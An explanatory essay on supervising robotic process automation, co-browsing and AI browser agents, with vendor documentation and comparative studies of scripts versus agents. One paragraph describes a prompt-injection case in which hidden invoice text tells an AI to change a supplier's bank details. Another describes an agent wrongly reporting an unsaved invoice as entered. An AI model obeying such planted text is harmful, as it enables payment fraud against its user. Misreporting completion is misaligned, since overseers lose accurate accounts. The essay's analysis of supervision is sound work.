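# Attended robotic process automation and co-browsing as precedents for supervised browser agents

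## What attended robots, co-browsing and browser agents are

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out office tasks by following a script through the same screens a person would use. The script opens a program, finds a field, types into it and presses a button. Vendors call the software that runs the script a robot. Some robots run on an employee's computer while the employee is there, and others run on machines that nobody watches. Support staff can also act remotely on a customer's web page or computer while the customer watches. AI models now operate web browsers too, and they choose their own steps. Supervising such a model raises questions that offices and help desks have faced for years: who may start the work, whose login it uses, when it should stop for a person, and who answers for the result.

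*A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (Laakmann, Ciftci and Janiesch, 2025) traces robotic process automation (RPA) to screen scraping, which recorded and replayed exact mouse movements, and to macros, which bundle several user actions into one command. RPA is typically used for what the paper calls the "swivel-chair" process, in which a person reads data in one program, applies a rule and types the result into another. A robot can do this through the screen, without changes to either program or a direct data connection between them. The British firm Blue Prism started in 2001 and released its first product, Automate, in 2003. Its marketing chief coined the term "robotic process automation" in 2012, according to the company's own account in SS&C Blue Prism's *Contact Us*. UiPath began in Bucharest in 2005 under the name DeskOver and released its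 first desktop automation line in 2013.

### One invoice, from recording to run

A clerk who receives a supplier's invoice by email and copies it into an accounting program is doing almost exactly the task Microsoft uses to teach Power Automate, its RPA product. In Microsoft's *Record Power Automate for desktop actions*, the learner opens an invoicing program and a recorder, presses record, creates a new invoice, fills in the date, account, contact, amount and status, and saves. The learner has to wait several seconds between actions and move between fields with the mouse, not keyboard shortcuts. A red outline appears on each control before the click and a blue highlight after it. If they do not appear, the recorder may have missed the step.

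Recording produces a list of steps. According to Microsoft's *Record desktop flows*, the recorder tracks mouse and keyboard activity in relation to the elements on the screen, so a step is an instruction such as "put this text in the Amount field". The script finds each field or button again by its selector, a stored description of that element, and the script can fail when the screen changes.

A learner who runs the recording unedited gets the same invoice again, with the same date and amount. Somebody has to replace the fixed values with variables before the script is useful. The recorder also cannot capture conditions or loops, so a developer has to add a rule such as "if the supplier is not on the list, stop" by hand. Laakmann and colleagues write that a recording follows the "happy path" and may overlook unusual cases. An exception is a case that the script cannot or is not allowed to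 finish, and that it hands to a person or reports as an error.

Developers can also assemble the script as a flowchart instead of recording it. Vu, Leopold and van der Aa (2025), in *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?*, examined the websites of 18 leading vendors and found that about 55 percent advertised recording. The figure does not measure how many customers build their robots by recording.

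The finished script goes to an orchestrator, the central server that deploys robots, assigns their work and can collect their logs. UiPath's server product is called Orchestrator. An administrator gives the clerk's account access to the script's folder, and the script appears in the Assistant, the desktop program UiPath customers use to run their attended robots. The clerk opens the email and starts the script, and the robot fills in the five fields and saves the record.

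Later lessons in the Microsoft course leave the clerk less to do. In *Integrate desktop flows with Outlook connector in Power Automate for desktop*, the email's arrival starts the process. In the *Power Automate* workshop, an AI tool reads the figures from the attached invoice and passes them to the script, which enters them in its usual fixed order. Before the supplier is paid, the automation waits for a human supervisor to confirm that the invoice is real and ready for payment. This is a checkpoint, a point at which the automation waits until a person approves, corrects or supplies something.

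### Attended and unattended robots

An attended robot runs on an employee's own computer while they are present, and the employee starts it directly or triggers it by an event. A schedule, a queue or another program starts an unattended robot, which usually runs on its own machine with nobody watching. All 18 vendors in the study by Vu and colleagues sell both. The two kinds also differ in whose session they use, and vendors define some of these distinctions differently.

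An employee usually starts an attended robot with a click, but events at the desk can also trigger it. UiPath's *Attended Vs Unattended Robots* gives the example of an incoming call, and UiPath's *Trigger-based attended automation* adds keypresses, hotkeys and minimising a window. Vu and colleagues give two examples of unattended robots: one sends out a report every day at nine, and the other archives an invoice as soon as another program signals that the firm has paid it.

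UiPath has slightly loosened its rules on starting attended robots. Its *Robot Types*, from 2020, barred them from running under a locked screen or being started from Orchestrator. Both rules remain, but developers can now start an attended process from Orchestrator to debug it. In a forum thread, *Can attended BOT be triggered from orchestrator*, one participant wrote that the ban on Orchestrator starts came with the 2020 release, because a remote start could interrupt someone during urgent work. That explanation is plausible, but it is the participant's and not UiPath's.

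Microsoft also separates the two kinds by how they start, but less strictly. Microsoft's *Attended and unattended scenarios* lists attended automation as manually triggered and unattended automation as automatically triggered. But the company's *Trigger desktop flows from cloud flows* shows that an automation on Microsoft's servers can start a script on a registered computer in either mode. An email could therefore start the invoice robot on the clerk's own screen without any action by the clerk, and the run would count as attended only because the clerk is signed in.

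An attended robot normally runs on the employee's computer, while an unattended one runs on a dedicated or virtual machine. Microsoft's *Run desktop flows* mentions a cheaper option, running unattended robots on staff computers at night or at weekends, but this depends on every employee remembering to sign out.

An attended robot works inside the employee's Windows session, the desktop that opens when the employee signs in, with that person's programs and rights. UiPath tells its customers never to give such a robot permissions that the employee lacks. In its example, one script both submits and approves expenses, so an employee could pause it after it has logged in as an approver and then approve any report. UiPath advises leaving the approval to an unattended robot with its own account and credentials that an administrator controls. Unattended robots also have to sign themselves in. According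 to Microsoft's *Run unattended desktop flows*, Power Automate opens a remote desktop session with the credentials its customer has supplied, runs the script, signs out and reports what it did.

Microsoft defines attended automation as automation that runs "when users are in front of their computers", and Infor's *Modes to run the automation* adds that the user can see it run. In Microsoft's unattended runs, the screen stays locked so that no one can see the robot at work. On Windows 10 and 11, an unattended run cannot go ahead if anyone has a session open on the machine, even a locked one.

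An employee who uses an attended robot does not have to watch it. The robot can work in a picture-in-picture session, a separate desktop on the same computer, while the employee does something else. (UiPath's current guide to this feature is titled *Robot session (previously Picture-in-Picture)*.) An "unattended" process can still involve a person's decision. Microsoft classes a process as unattended even when a manager has to approve something halfway through, because it counts the manager as a "third party" to the automation. The supervisor who confirms the invoice would be a third party in this sense, because they make a decision about the invoice but do not see the robot type it in.

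Laakmann and colleagues also list a hybrid relation, in which a person and a robot work as partners. Only 4 of the 45 publications they reviewed discuss it, and none of those 4 is a report from practice.

### Co-browsing, remote support and browser agents

In co-browsing, two people view, and sometimes operate, the same web page at once, without sharing the rest of the screen. Saul Greenberg and Mark Roseman of the University of Calgary published an early version, GroupWeb, in 1996, according to GroupLab's *Publications of 1996*. GroupLab says that when one participant followed a link, the same page opened on everyone's screen, and each person had a pointer that the others could see. Greenberg and Roseman intended it for distance teaching and conferences. *Acuity Launches WebCenter Express* (Nicholls, 1998) reported on a product for live sales help that combined text chat with synchronised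 browser screens. The clothing retailer Lands' End introduced its own service in September 1999. As Chief Marketer's *Adding the Human Factor* describes it, a customer clicked a link and left a phone number, and a support representative called back while both looked at the same web pages. A Lands' End employee told the trade editor Alicia Orr that staff could walk customers through the site "when they allow us to", so the customer's permission was part of the practice from early on. *Instant Co-Browsing Lightweight Real-Time Collaborative Web Browsing* (Esenther, 2002) presented a simpler system for casual users that synchronised pointing and scrolling. In 2014 two large makers of business software, Oracle and Pegasystems, each bought a co-browsing firm. Current products can also mask chosen fields, such as a card number, by removing or covering them so that the other party never receives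 their contents.

In remote support, the representative sees the customer's whole screen, not just a web page, and with permission controls the mouse and keyboard, which makes it possible to open files, change settings and install programs. Microsoft built a tool of this kind, Remote Assistance, into Windows XP in 2001. The customer normally has to let the representative in by running a program, reading out a code or accepting a request, and can then watch everything that happens on the screen, but may not understand it.

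A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser and chooses its own steps toward a goal given in words. The clerk might write "enter the invoice in this morning's email into the accounting system". The model receives a picture or text version of the page, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and repeats this with each updated page until it determines that the task is finished. Nobody has recorded the order of the fields in advance. Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard in October 2024. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which used a browser on OpenAI's servers and asked the user to step in for logins and payment details. In October 2025 OpenAI included an agent in its own browser, Atlas. RPA firms have also moved toward agents. UiPath launched a platform for AI agents alongside its robots in April 2025, and SS&C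 Blue Prism launched WorkHQ, which coordinates agents, robots and people, in April 2026. A takeover is when the person assumes control of the mouse and keyboard from an agent, a robot or a representative.

### Who acts, who watches and who answers

The table compares the five arrangements. Its last column, on who answers for the work, is the least clear-cut. An attended robot uses the employee's account, so its work is in the employee's name and the employee answers for it. For an unattended robot, the organisation has to appoint somebody. US federal agencies use the title "bot custodian" for the employee who runs a robot and answers for it. The organisation also needs an audit trail, a record of which robot did what and on whose authority.

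| Arrangement | Who acts | Who watches | Who can stop the action | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended robot | The robot, in the employee's session | The employee, if they look | The employee, at the desk | The employee whose account the robot uses |
| Unattended robot | The robot, usually under its own account | Nobody during the run; staff may read the logs later | An administrator, through the orchestrator | The staff who own the process |
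| Co-browsing | The customer and, where the customer allows it, the representative | Each watches the other | Either of them, by ending the session | The representative's employer for the help; the customer for what they submit |
| Remote support | The representative, on the customer's computer | The customer | The customer, by closing the session | The representative and their employer |
| Browser agent | The AI model, often in the user's own accounts | The user, if present | The user, by a pause or a takeover | Unsettled: the user, the user's employer or the company that supplies the agent |

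The watchers in this table differ in how well they can judge what they see. The clerk beside an attended robot has entered hundreds of invoices and will probably notice a wrong amount. In co-browsing and remote support, the watcher is usually the less expert party, since customers ask for help with things they cannot do themselves. A customer can watch a representative open a settings window without knowing whether it is the right one. A browser agent's user can be in either position. A clerk who hands over a routine invoice can check the work, but someone who hands over a tax form because they do not understand it has the same difficulty as the customer.

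## How a script and a model each operate a page, and how each fails

A robot and a browser agent can look much alike as they fill in the same invoice form, but they fail in different ways, so the clerk supervising them has to watch for different errors.

### One step of a script

Suppose the script has reached the step that enters the invoice total in the Amount field. The robot first finds the field by its selector, because the field's screen position changes when windows move or pages scroll. UiPath's *About Selectors* describes a selector as a fragment of XML, a text format for structured data. The fragment lists identifying details of the field and of everything that contains it, starting with the program's main window. The robot searches the screen for an element with the same details.

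Next, UiPath's typing action waits 0.2 seconds by default, and it can also wait for part or all of the page to load. The robot then clears the field and types the total. A developer can add a check after the typing that reads the field back and compares it with the expected text, or looks for something that should have appeared or disappeared. If the check fails, the robot can type the total again. If the step still hasn't worked when the time limit runs out, 30 seconds by default, the robot raises an error and the run stops. If the developer has turned on "Continue on error", the robot instead moves on to the next step regardless of the error.

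The check only compares the field with the text in the script's own data, so a wrong total passes if the robot typed it correctly. It can also fail for technical reasons. In the UiPath forum thread *Activity Type into error*, fabiocarra reported a check that expected the name "ADATUM CORPORATION" and found empty text. One reply suggested switching verification off if it was unnecessary. Another explained that UiPath sometimes cannot read text back from a field, and listed other fixes. Switching the check off would let the robot continue, but if the field really was empty, the robot would save an invoice without a company name and report no error.

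### How the script fails on an invoice

The script may halt. If the accounting program gives the Amount field a new internal name every time it starts, a selector that relies on the name will stop matching, and an update to the program can have the same effect. UiPath's *Technical Tuesday* calls interface changes the primary cause of robot failures and says repairs take from a few hours to weeks. The article promotes a repair product, so UiPath has a reason to overstate the problem. A halt is the easiest failure for the clerk to notice, but somebody still has to find out how much of the invoice the robot saved before it stopped.

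A worse failure occurs when the selector matches the wrong field. If two fields on a form have identical details, a developer can tell them apart by their order, using an attribute called "idx". Suppose Amount is the second such field, and the software maker adds a Discount field above it, so that Discount is now second. The robot would type the total into Discount, read Discount back, find the expected text and continue. UiPath's *Large idx in Selectors* advises developers to avoid the attribute because the order of fields can change.

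UiPath also offers looser ways to find an element. According to its guide to the click action, these include approximate ("fuzzy") selectors, image matching and a "semantic selector", which uses a language model to find the element from a written description. Looser matching lets the robot keep working after small changes to the page, but makes the robot more likely to select the wrong element.

A script can also find every field and still do the wrong thing because its rule or data is faulty. Alexiou (2020), writing as an IT auditor in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation*, gives the example of a robot that reads figures from an image of the screen and misses the decimal point in an invoice for $1000.00, which would multiply the amount by a hundred. A clerk's typing error usually affects one invoice, but a faulty rule affects every invoice the robot applies it to. MeriTalk reported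 a large-scale case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where a system introduced in 2020 reads documents such as death certificates and generates decisions on benefit claims. From a sample of 150 claims, the department's inspector general estimated that 10,300 of 12,500 contained an error. The system may not have been a robot that clicks through screens, but a faulty rule in RPA would spread in the same way. FedScoop reported that auditors at another federal agency had warned that a bot could overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed, though the agency disputed the finding.

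### One step of a browser agent

A browser agent has no stored step for the Amount field. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRPA*, describe in detail how such an agent arrives at one:

1. The model receives the task, a record of its earlier reasoning and actions, a screenshot with labels on the elements, and a list of those elements drawn from the page's code.
2. It writes an analysis of the page and a checklist of what it has done and what remains, and then chooses one action, such as clicking element 2.
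3. Software carries out the action, and the page changes.
4. A second model compares the page before and after, and summarises what the action did.
5. The loop starts again with the new page, until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on steps. The limit was 25 steps in one of their web tests.

Chen and colleagues treat this formally as a partially observable process. At step *t* the agent takes action *a*ₜ, which moves the program from state *s*ₜ to state *s*ₜ₊₁, but the agent receives only an observation *o*ₜ₊₁ of the new state. For example, the screen may show an invoice total in the right field when the accounting program has not saved it, and the agent can observe only the screen.

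A model that reads the page's visible labels can handle some changes that would stop a script. If the software maker renames the Amount field internally or moves it to the other side of the form, the model can still find it by its label. But the model can misread the goal. If the morning's email contains a new invoice and a reminder about an old one, the model may enter the old one a second time. Every field would be correct, so the clerk would see nothing wrong on the screen unless they remembered the earlier payment.

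Text on the page can also redirect the agent. A fraudulent supplier could add a line in small print telling any AI system that reads the invoice to change the supplier's bank details. The model receives the clerk's request and the page's text together as input, and it may follow the supplier's line instead of the request. A scripted robot might copy the same line into a description field, or the line might trigger a rule that the developer wrote, but it could not add a new step to the script.

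The agent also decides when the work is finished. It might read a message that the program has saved a draft, wrongly treat the invoice as entered, and report that to the clerk. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the test environment checked the final result and scored each attempt as 1 or 0. A clerk's accounting program does not normally provide such a score, so somebody has to open the record to check that the invoice was entered.

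### Direct comparisons

Only a few studies have run a script and an agent on the same work. In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) compared UiPath with Anthropic's computer-use tool, running Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. They took three exercises from a practice website for RPA developers. In the first, the software had to copy employee data from a spreadsheet into a web form that rearranged its fields after each entry. In the second, it had to watch a fictional share price and notify the user when the price fell below $70. In the third, it had to read four invoices, in two layouts, and write their details to a file. They ran each exercise ten times with each tool, except for the changing form, which they tried only once with the agent.

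| Exercise | Script: successes and mean time | Agent: successes and mean time | Time to first working version (script / agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing form | 10 of 10, 139.8 s | 0 of 1 | about 40 min / none |
| Share price | 10 of 10, 53.9 s | 9 of 10, 109.8 s | about 38 min / 10 min |
| Four invoices | 10 of 10, 20 s | 6 of 10, 202.8 s | about 240 min / 15 min |

The script was clearly faster. The difference in reliability is less certain, because ten runs are too few to rule out chance even on the invoices (p = 0.087). The agent found the right places on the changing form, but its application froze before it could finish. On the invoices it sometimes opened LibreOffice, an office program it did not need, and those runs usually failed.

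The building times come from one developer who built each version once. The 240 minutes include about an hour of reading documentation and another hour of correcting a formatting mistake, and the paper is inconsistent about whether its times exclude such mistakes. Still, the figures give a rough idea of when a script is worth building. On the invoices, the script took 225 minutes longer to build and saved about three minutes per run. If a clerk has to watch each run, the script recovers the extra building time after about 74 runs, or sooner if the clerk also has to redo the agent's failures. Repairs to the script would raise that number.

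Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*. With patients' consent and a physician's login, they had a script and an agent each collect mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal. Each had to find every patient, pick out reports from 2024 and 2025, and leave behind duplicates and surgical letters with similar names. The script used Playwright, a tool for automating browsers. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and cheap model from 2025. Both went through the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

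The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent took 207. Each report cost 3 cents with the script and about 19 cents with the agent. Out of 456 decisions to download or leave a document, the script made 5 errors and the agent made 16. All of the script's errors were unwanted downloads. The agent made 11 unwanted downloads and missed 5 reports, all in the first round.

Schulz and colleagues nevertheless call the two equally reliable at the workflow, because both scored 100 percent on logging in, finding registered patients and downloading everything expected for each patient. The last score seems inconsistent with the five missed reports. There is also little evidence on scaling, because daily limits on use of the model restricted each batch to 16 patients and nobody tested larger volumes. At the measured speeds, one round of 69 patients takes the agent about four hours and the script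 less than 19 minutes.

The study provides even less evidence about maintenance, because the portal's layout did not change. Průcha and colleagues used a changing form, but the script passed all ten runs there. Neither experiment therefore includes a case where a changed page stopped the script but the agent finished the job. Agents can plausibly adapt to such changes, and Průcha and colleagues saw some of this, but these results do not measure how much it helps. Current models are considerably stronger than the two in these experiments, so the agents' error rates are probably out of date. The speed gap will probably shrink more slowly, because an agent has to call a model at every step.

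### Models that write or repair scripts

Several research groups have tried to avoid this cost by having a model write the script once. Ye, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *ProAgent*, had GPT-4 turn a plain-language request into a program that called a model during the run only where a fixed rule would not work. In their example, the program read a list of business lines, and a model decided whether each one served consumers or other businesses. The model could only choose between two branches already in the program. In the second branch, a model also wrote an email to the manager, so part of the output was not fixed in advance. Ye and colleagues showed that the idea could work but tested it on only one scenario.

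In AutoRPA, the system by Chen and colleagues, a browser agent first performs an example task by the loop described above. A second model then replaces each fixed action, such as a click at certain coordinates, with code that finds the element by its label or type. A third model combines this code into a script with conditions and loops. The system runs the script on up to three example tasks. When the script fails, the agent usually takes over at that point and finishes the task, and the third model uses the agent's solution to rewrite the script.

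Chen and colleagues tested AutoRPA on 116 kinds of task in 20 Android apps. With GPT-5, the agent alone completed 74.1 percent of tasks and used about 142,500 tokens per task (tokens are the units of text that models process and providers bill for). The scripts alone completed 70.7 percent with 6,200 tokens. When the agent handled the kinds of task for which no script had passed its checks, the combined system completed 75.9 percent with 30,600 tokens. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, success fell from 51.7 to 32.5 percent when the model wrote the script without an agent's run of the task to work from.

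The scripts still call a model when several elements match or when a page needs interpreting, so their runs are not completely fixed. Chen and colleagues measure success by the average of 1 − *r* + *λc* across tasks, which their system is designed to minimise. Here *r* is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, *c* is the number of tokens used, and *λ* sets how much token use counts. A script that stops before saving an invoice and one that pays the wrong supplier both score *r* = 0, though anyone using such a system for payments would want to treat the second failure as much worse.

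*AppAgent-Claw* (2026) starts from a person's demonstration instead. It stores images and window details from each step, then replays the steps by matching them to the current screen within set limits. It has fallbacks for when a match fails.

RPA vendors mostly use models to repair scripts that people have already written. UiPath's Healing Agent can suggest a fix after a failure or apply one during the run, according to *What is Healing Agent?* It might close a pop-up, then adjust the selector, then add a delay. UiPath's *Use cases for Healing Agent* says that it tests a new selector before repeating the failed step. It also compares the results of AI-based and fixed repair methods to reduce wrong matches, according to UiPath's *Recovery strategies*. The comparison is sensible, but agreement between the methods does not prove that they have found the right field.

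A robot that is repaired during the run also carries out a step that no one has reviewed. UiPath customers can prevent this for any single action by limiting the software to recommending a repair, and a cautious company could do so for the step that saves or pays an invoice. Oracle's *Configure AI-Assisted Self-Healing Robots* describes a robot that recovers during the run. Developers can afterwards verify the AI's recommendation and build it into a new version.

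Other hybrids keep the sequence fixed and give a model one part of the work. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that many established RPA and workflow platforms now include blocks that call a model, for example to draft a reply to a customer. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates of this general kind on n8n, an open-source automation platform. In 41.8 percent, the model's output passed through some fixed logic before it could reach an outside service such as email or a database. In another 26.5 percent, it went to the service directly. Only 2.8 percent had a detectable step where a person approved the action. Users share these templates, often as examples, and companies may add approvals to the versions they run.

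One template in the study processes invoices. Text recognition turns the uploaded file into text, and a Claude model picks out fields such as the supplier and the amount due. Ordinary code then cleans up the output, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. Unclear cases go to a person, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. Tang and colleagues note that the code mostly catches malformed, inconsistent or duplicate data. If the model reads 1,000 as 7,000 on a new invoice but the output is otherwise well formed and consistent, the checks may well miss the error.

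### Review before the run and supervision during it

The main difference for a supervisor is when they can find out what the software will do. A developer can read the invoice script before its first run, test it on sample invoices and ask the clerk whether the rules are right. UiPath's *Workflow Analyzer rules* lists automatic checks on a script's design, including rules on order-based selectors and on whether actions have verification. Once the script is approved, the robot repeats the same instructions on every invoice. With a browser agent, the clerk can read the request beforehand, but the agent decides the individual steps during the run.

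Schulz and colleagues traced their script's unwanted downloads to its rule for choosing a frame, a separate document displayed inside the web page. The script sometimes chose the largest frame when the report was in another one, or tried to read a frame that was still loading. They corrected the rule and did not see the problem again. But they could not say why the agent missed five reports in one week and none in the next, and left the question to later research. An agent's good run is some evidence about the next one, but a supervisor cannot rely on it the way they can rely on a corrected rule.

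The difference between a script and a model also affects how much work supervision takes. Alexiou argues that a person who checks a robot's output thoroughly has to do the task again, which removes the benefit of having a robot. With a script, a company can do much of that checking in one review that covers thousands of runs. A browser agent needs attention on every run if it chooses new steps each time.

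One good reply to this argument is that scripts also run on pages that nobody tested. A reviewer could approve every line of the invoice script and still not foresee the new Discount field, and Schulz and colleagues found their script's frame problem only after they had moved the script to the cloud. Review covers the instructions and the pages that people thought to try, but not next month's update to the accounting program. Even so, an approved script can make far fewer kinds of mistakes than a model. It may type the total into the wrong field, but it will not open another program or write to the supplier unless someone has included that step.

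The other reply is that companies can confine agents too, by approving a plan in advance, limiting the agent to certain websites and actions, and leaving delicate steps to ordinary code. Schulz and colleagues did part of this. Their agent navigated the portal, but a fixed tool checked and saved each report, and the agent had to return its results in a set format. How well these limits hold depends on what enforces them. Průcha and colleagues gave their agent step-by-step instructions for the invoices and named the text editor it should use, but it still sometimes opened LibreOffice. It couldn't have done so if its software had offered no way to open other programs.

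I think the case for confinement is strongest where the steps are already well known, as with a routine invoice. But a company that knows the steps that well can usually write a script, or have a model write one. Agents are most useful for work whose steps nobody has set out, and an approved plan for such work has to leave some choices open. For example, a clerk can approve the plan "Enter the total in the accounting system," but the model still has to decide which number is the total and which field it goes in.

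## How a person and a robot share one computer

An attended robot and an employee often have to share one mouse and keyboard. According to Microsoft's *Mouse and keyboard actions*, Power Automate sends keystrokes to the window in front unless the developer chooses another target. If the invoice robot relies on this default and the clerk clicks on an email just before it types the total, the total goes into the email. The clerk can't work properly either, because the robot keeps moving the pointer and bringing its own window to the front.

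A tutorial on UiPath's forum, *How to use UiPath's Block User Input Activity Example in Studio*, describes a robot that "fights the user over mouse and keyboard control". In *Temporarily block user input*, a question on the support forum of the software maker Pegasystems, a customer describes a long attended process that an employee could disrupt with any click or keystroke. The customer's company had told staff to do no other work while it ran, but some still tried. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development abandoned a robot because its user could not work while it ran.

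Developers can block the employee's input, send the robot's actions to the program without using the physical mouse, or give the robot its own desktop. Each option also affects what the employee can see and how they can stop the robot.

### Blocking the employee's input

Windows has a built-in function that stops mouse and keyboard input from reaching programs. According to Microsoft's *BlockInput*, the thread that turned on the block can still send keystrokes, and only that thread can lift the block. But Windows restores the person's input if that thread exits unexpectedly or the person presses Ctrl+Alt+Del, so an employee can get the keyboard back without knowing anything about the robot.

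Power Automate's own action for blocking input works only if the software runs with administrator rights, which many clerks do not have. A company that uses the action may therefore have to give an attended robot permissions the employee lacks, which UiPath tells its own customers never to do.

In UiPath, the developer can block the mouse, the keyboard or both, and chooses a key combination that restores them. According to UiPath's *Block User Input*, the combination works even if other keys are down, in case the robot hangs while sending keystrokes. Once someone has used the combination, the robot cannot block input again during that run. UiPath cannot block some touchpad and touchscreen gestures because they reach Windows as software events, which the robot also uses. In the current version, UiPath returns control automatically when the protected steps are finished, unless the developer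 has turned this off.

The key combination restores the clerk's input but does not stop the robot. If the clerk sees the total going into the Discount field, they have to remember the combination, press it, and then stop the run. The robot keeps typing until then, and could fill several more fields and perhaps save the invoice.

### Acting without the physical mouse

A robot can also send its action directly to the program without moving the pointer. UiPath's *Input methods* compares four ways to click or type. Hardware events imitate the physical mouse and keyboard. Window messages go directly to the target program, "Simulate" uses that program's own technology, and the Chromium API works with Chrome and Edge.

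| Method | Stated compatibility | Works in the background | Keyboard shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware events | 100% | No | Yes |
| Window messages | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Simulate | 99% of web apps, 60% of desktop apps | Yes | No |
| Chromium API | 100% in Chrome and Edge | Yes | Yes |

UiPath does not explain how it arrived at the percentages, so they are best treated as rough guidance. They suggest that this remedy works well for an accounting program in a browser and less reliably for an older desktop program. Even one step that needs the real mouse brings the collision back. Steps that rely on images of the screen run in the foreground even when a developer selects UiPath's background setting.

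A robot that works in the background is also harder to watch. It can fill in the whole invoice behind the clerk's email window without moving the pointer, and the clerk sees the form only if they bring it to the front. The clerk and the robot still share the same programs, so if the clerk opens another invoice in the accounting program during the run, the robot may find the wrong form open.

### A separate desktop for the robot

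Companies can also run the robot in a picture-in-picture session. An older UiPath guide, *Deep Dive with PiP*, explains that without this feature, an employee who used the computer during a run "might break the workflow". UiPath and Microsoft both offer two versions, the child session and the virtual desktop.

A child session is a second Windows session for the same person on the same computer. Microsoft's *Child Sessions* describes it as a "loopback" connection, in which the computer connects to itself through Remote Desktop, the Windows feature people normally use to operate another machine. The robot runs its own programs with separate mouse and keyboard input, and its desktop appears in a window on the employee's screen. Windows allows one active child session at a time and ends it when the main session ends, so a clerk who signs out could interrupt the robot partway through an invoice.

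Running two sessions on one computer causes problems. According to Microsoft's *Run desktop flows in picture-in-picture*, Office programs cannot be open in both at once, and programs that start with Windows start again in the robot's session. A browser cannot use the same profile in both sessions, so the robot's browser normally gets a separate one. If the robot needs the clerk's cookies or saved passwords, UiPath lets a developer share the clerk's profile, but then the browser works in only one session at a time. UiPath's *PiP* reports that a second copy of Cisco's AnyConnect, which connects staff to a company network, could disconnect the employee's own copy. Because of these conflicts, developers need to test a script in this mode. UiPath has them record whether they have done so, and starts an untested script in the main session.

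A virtual desktop is a separate desktop within the employee's existing Windows session. Microsoft offers its version as a preview and calls it "fully isolated", mainly meaning that each run starts from a clean state and does not depend on which programs the employee has open. The label is confusing because it is the child session that has its own Windows session. The tradeoff is that the robot cannot use direct mouse or keyboard input, take screenshots or find things by their image.

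UiPath's virtual desktop is less separate from the main desktop than a child session is, in at least one respect. According to UiPath's *Robot session*, the robot does not have to restart programs that are already open on the main desktop. *Technology Comparison*, also from UiPath, recommends the virtual desktop when either would work, because it starts faster and uses fewer resources. Child sessions are better for complex scripts that need hardware events or images.

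### Watching, stopping and reconstructing a run

A child session is fairly easy to watch because its window can stay on top of the employee's other windows. Microsoft's "View only" option blocks the employee's input in that window, so a stray click cannot disrupt the robot. The employee must turn the option off to correct a mistake there, such as a wrong total.

A robot's work is harder to follow on a virtual desktop. In Microsoft's version, the clerk uses one button to open the robot's desktop and another to return to their own, so they apparently have to leave their own work to watch. UiPath shows a preview, but only of the main monitor. UiPath warns that if the accounting program opens on a second monitor, its window looks black in the preview while the robot keeps working in it. A clerk who sees the black area might reasonably think nothing is happening.

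In UiPath's child session, closing the window stops the process after the clerk confirms. In Microsoft's virtual desktop, closing it only ends the clerk's view, and the run continues until it finishes or someone stops it manually. A clerk used to UiPath could close the window in Microsoft's product and wrongly believe they had stopped a payment.

UiPath also has a "Join" button that expands the robot's session to full screen so that the employee can interact with it. UiPath's instructions for joining do not mention any pause in the script. If the robot keeps going, an employee who joins to correct a field will again collide with it, this time inside the robot's session, so stopping the run first would be safer.

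A run can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards. Without screenshots, a log may show that the robot clicked Save but not the warning that appeared next. A child session also shares its clipboard with the main session, and scripts do use the clipboard. Microsoft's typing example, for instance, uses Ctrl+C to copy text from an email. If the clerk copies a sentence from a letter just after the robot copies an invoice number, the robot may paste the sentence into the invoice. A log that recorded only "paste" would make this look like a fault in the script.

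Running the robot under the clerk's account can also make it hard to tell who changed an invoice. When the clerk and the robot had to share one mouse, the clerk could hardly have edited invoices by hand during a run. With two sessions, they can edit different invoices in the same minute, and the accounting program may list both changes under the clerk's name. An investigator would then need the robot's logs to tell the changes apart.

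### What remains of "attended"

The main benefit of picture-in-picture is that the employee can do other work while the robot runs, but this also makes them less likely to watch it. UiPath's older guide encourages employees to answer calls, write emails and edit documents during a run. An employee concentrating on those tasks is probably not reading every field in the preview. "Attended" then means that someone is signed in and nearby while doing other work.

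Separation may reduce watching less than this suggests, because people did not necessarily watch before. The staff in the Pegasystems question tried to multitask even though their company had told them not to and their clicks could break the process. Blocking their input would have protected the process, but they could still have turned to their phones or left the desk.

A separate session can also make it easier for a clerk to step in. The clerk's mouse stays free, so they can stop the run as soon as they notice an error, provided they know what the close button does. If the robot has blocked their keyboard, they may not be able to act on the error at once.

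Researchers have measured supervisors' attention in other kinds of automated work, but no study seems to have measured how often employees look at a picture-in-picture window or how many errors they catch there. The Pegasystems question is one customer's account of a robot on the main desktop. It is decent evidence that people want to do other work during a run, but it doesn't show where they look when they can. A fairly simple experiment would be to have the robot put a total in the wrong field and compare how many clerks notice when it runs on the main desktop with how many notice when it runs in a preview window.

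It is probably acceptable for the clerk not to watch a routine script, because a developer can test it beforehand and a short run leaves the clerk little time to intervene. But a company that relies on the clerk to catch wrong totals should add a checkpoint before the robot saves the invoice, rather than assume the clerk is watching the preview.

The trade-off is harder with AI agents, which need more supervision and take longer. Few people would mind giving up their computer while a short script runs, but an agent that takes it over for several minutes at a time quickly becomes a nuisance.

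### UFO² puts an AI agent in the same window

*UFO²* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that operates Windows programs from requests in ordinary language. One agent divides the request into smaller tasks, and other agents carry them out in individual programs. According to the paper, most earlier agents took over the real mouse and keyboard and could occupy the user's desktop for minutes. To avoid this, the team, based mainly at Microsoft, runs its agents in a picture-in-picture desktop.

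UFO² separates the agent's work from the user's with a technique taken directly from RPA. It creates a second session on the same computer through a Remote Desktop loopback, the technique behind child sessions, and shows it in a window that the user can move or minimise. Each session has its own queue for mouse and keyboard input, so the agent's clicks cannot land on the user's desktop. Programs in the agent's session use the user's identity, credentials, settings and network connection.

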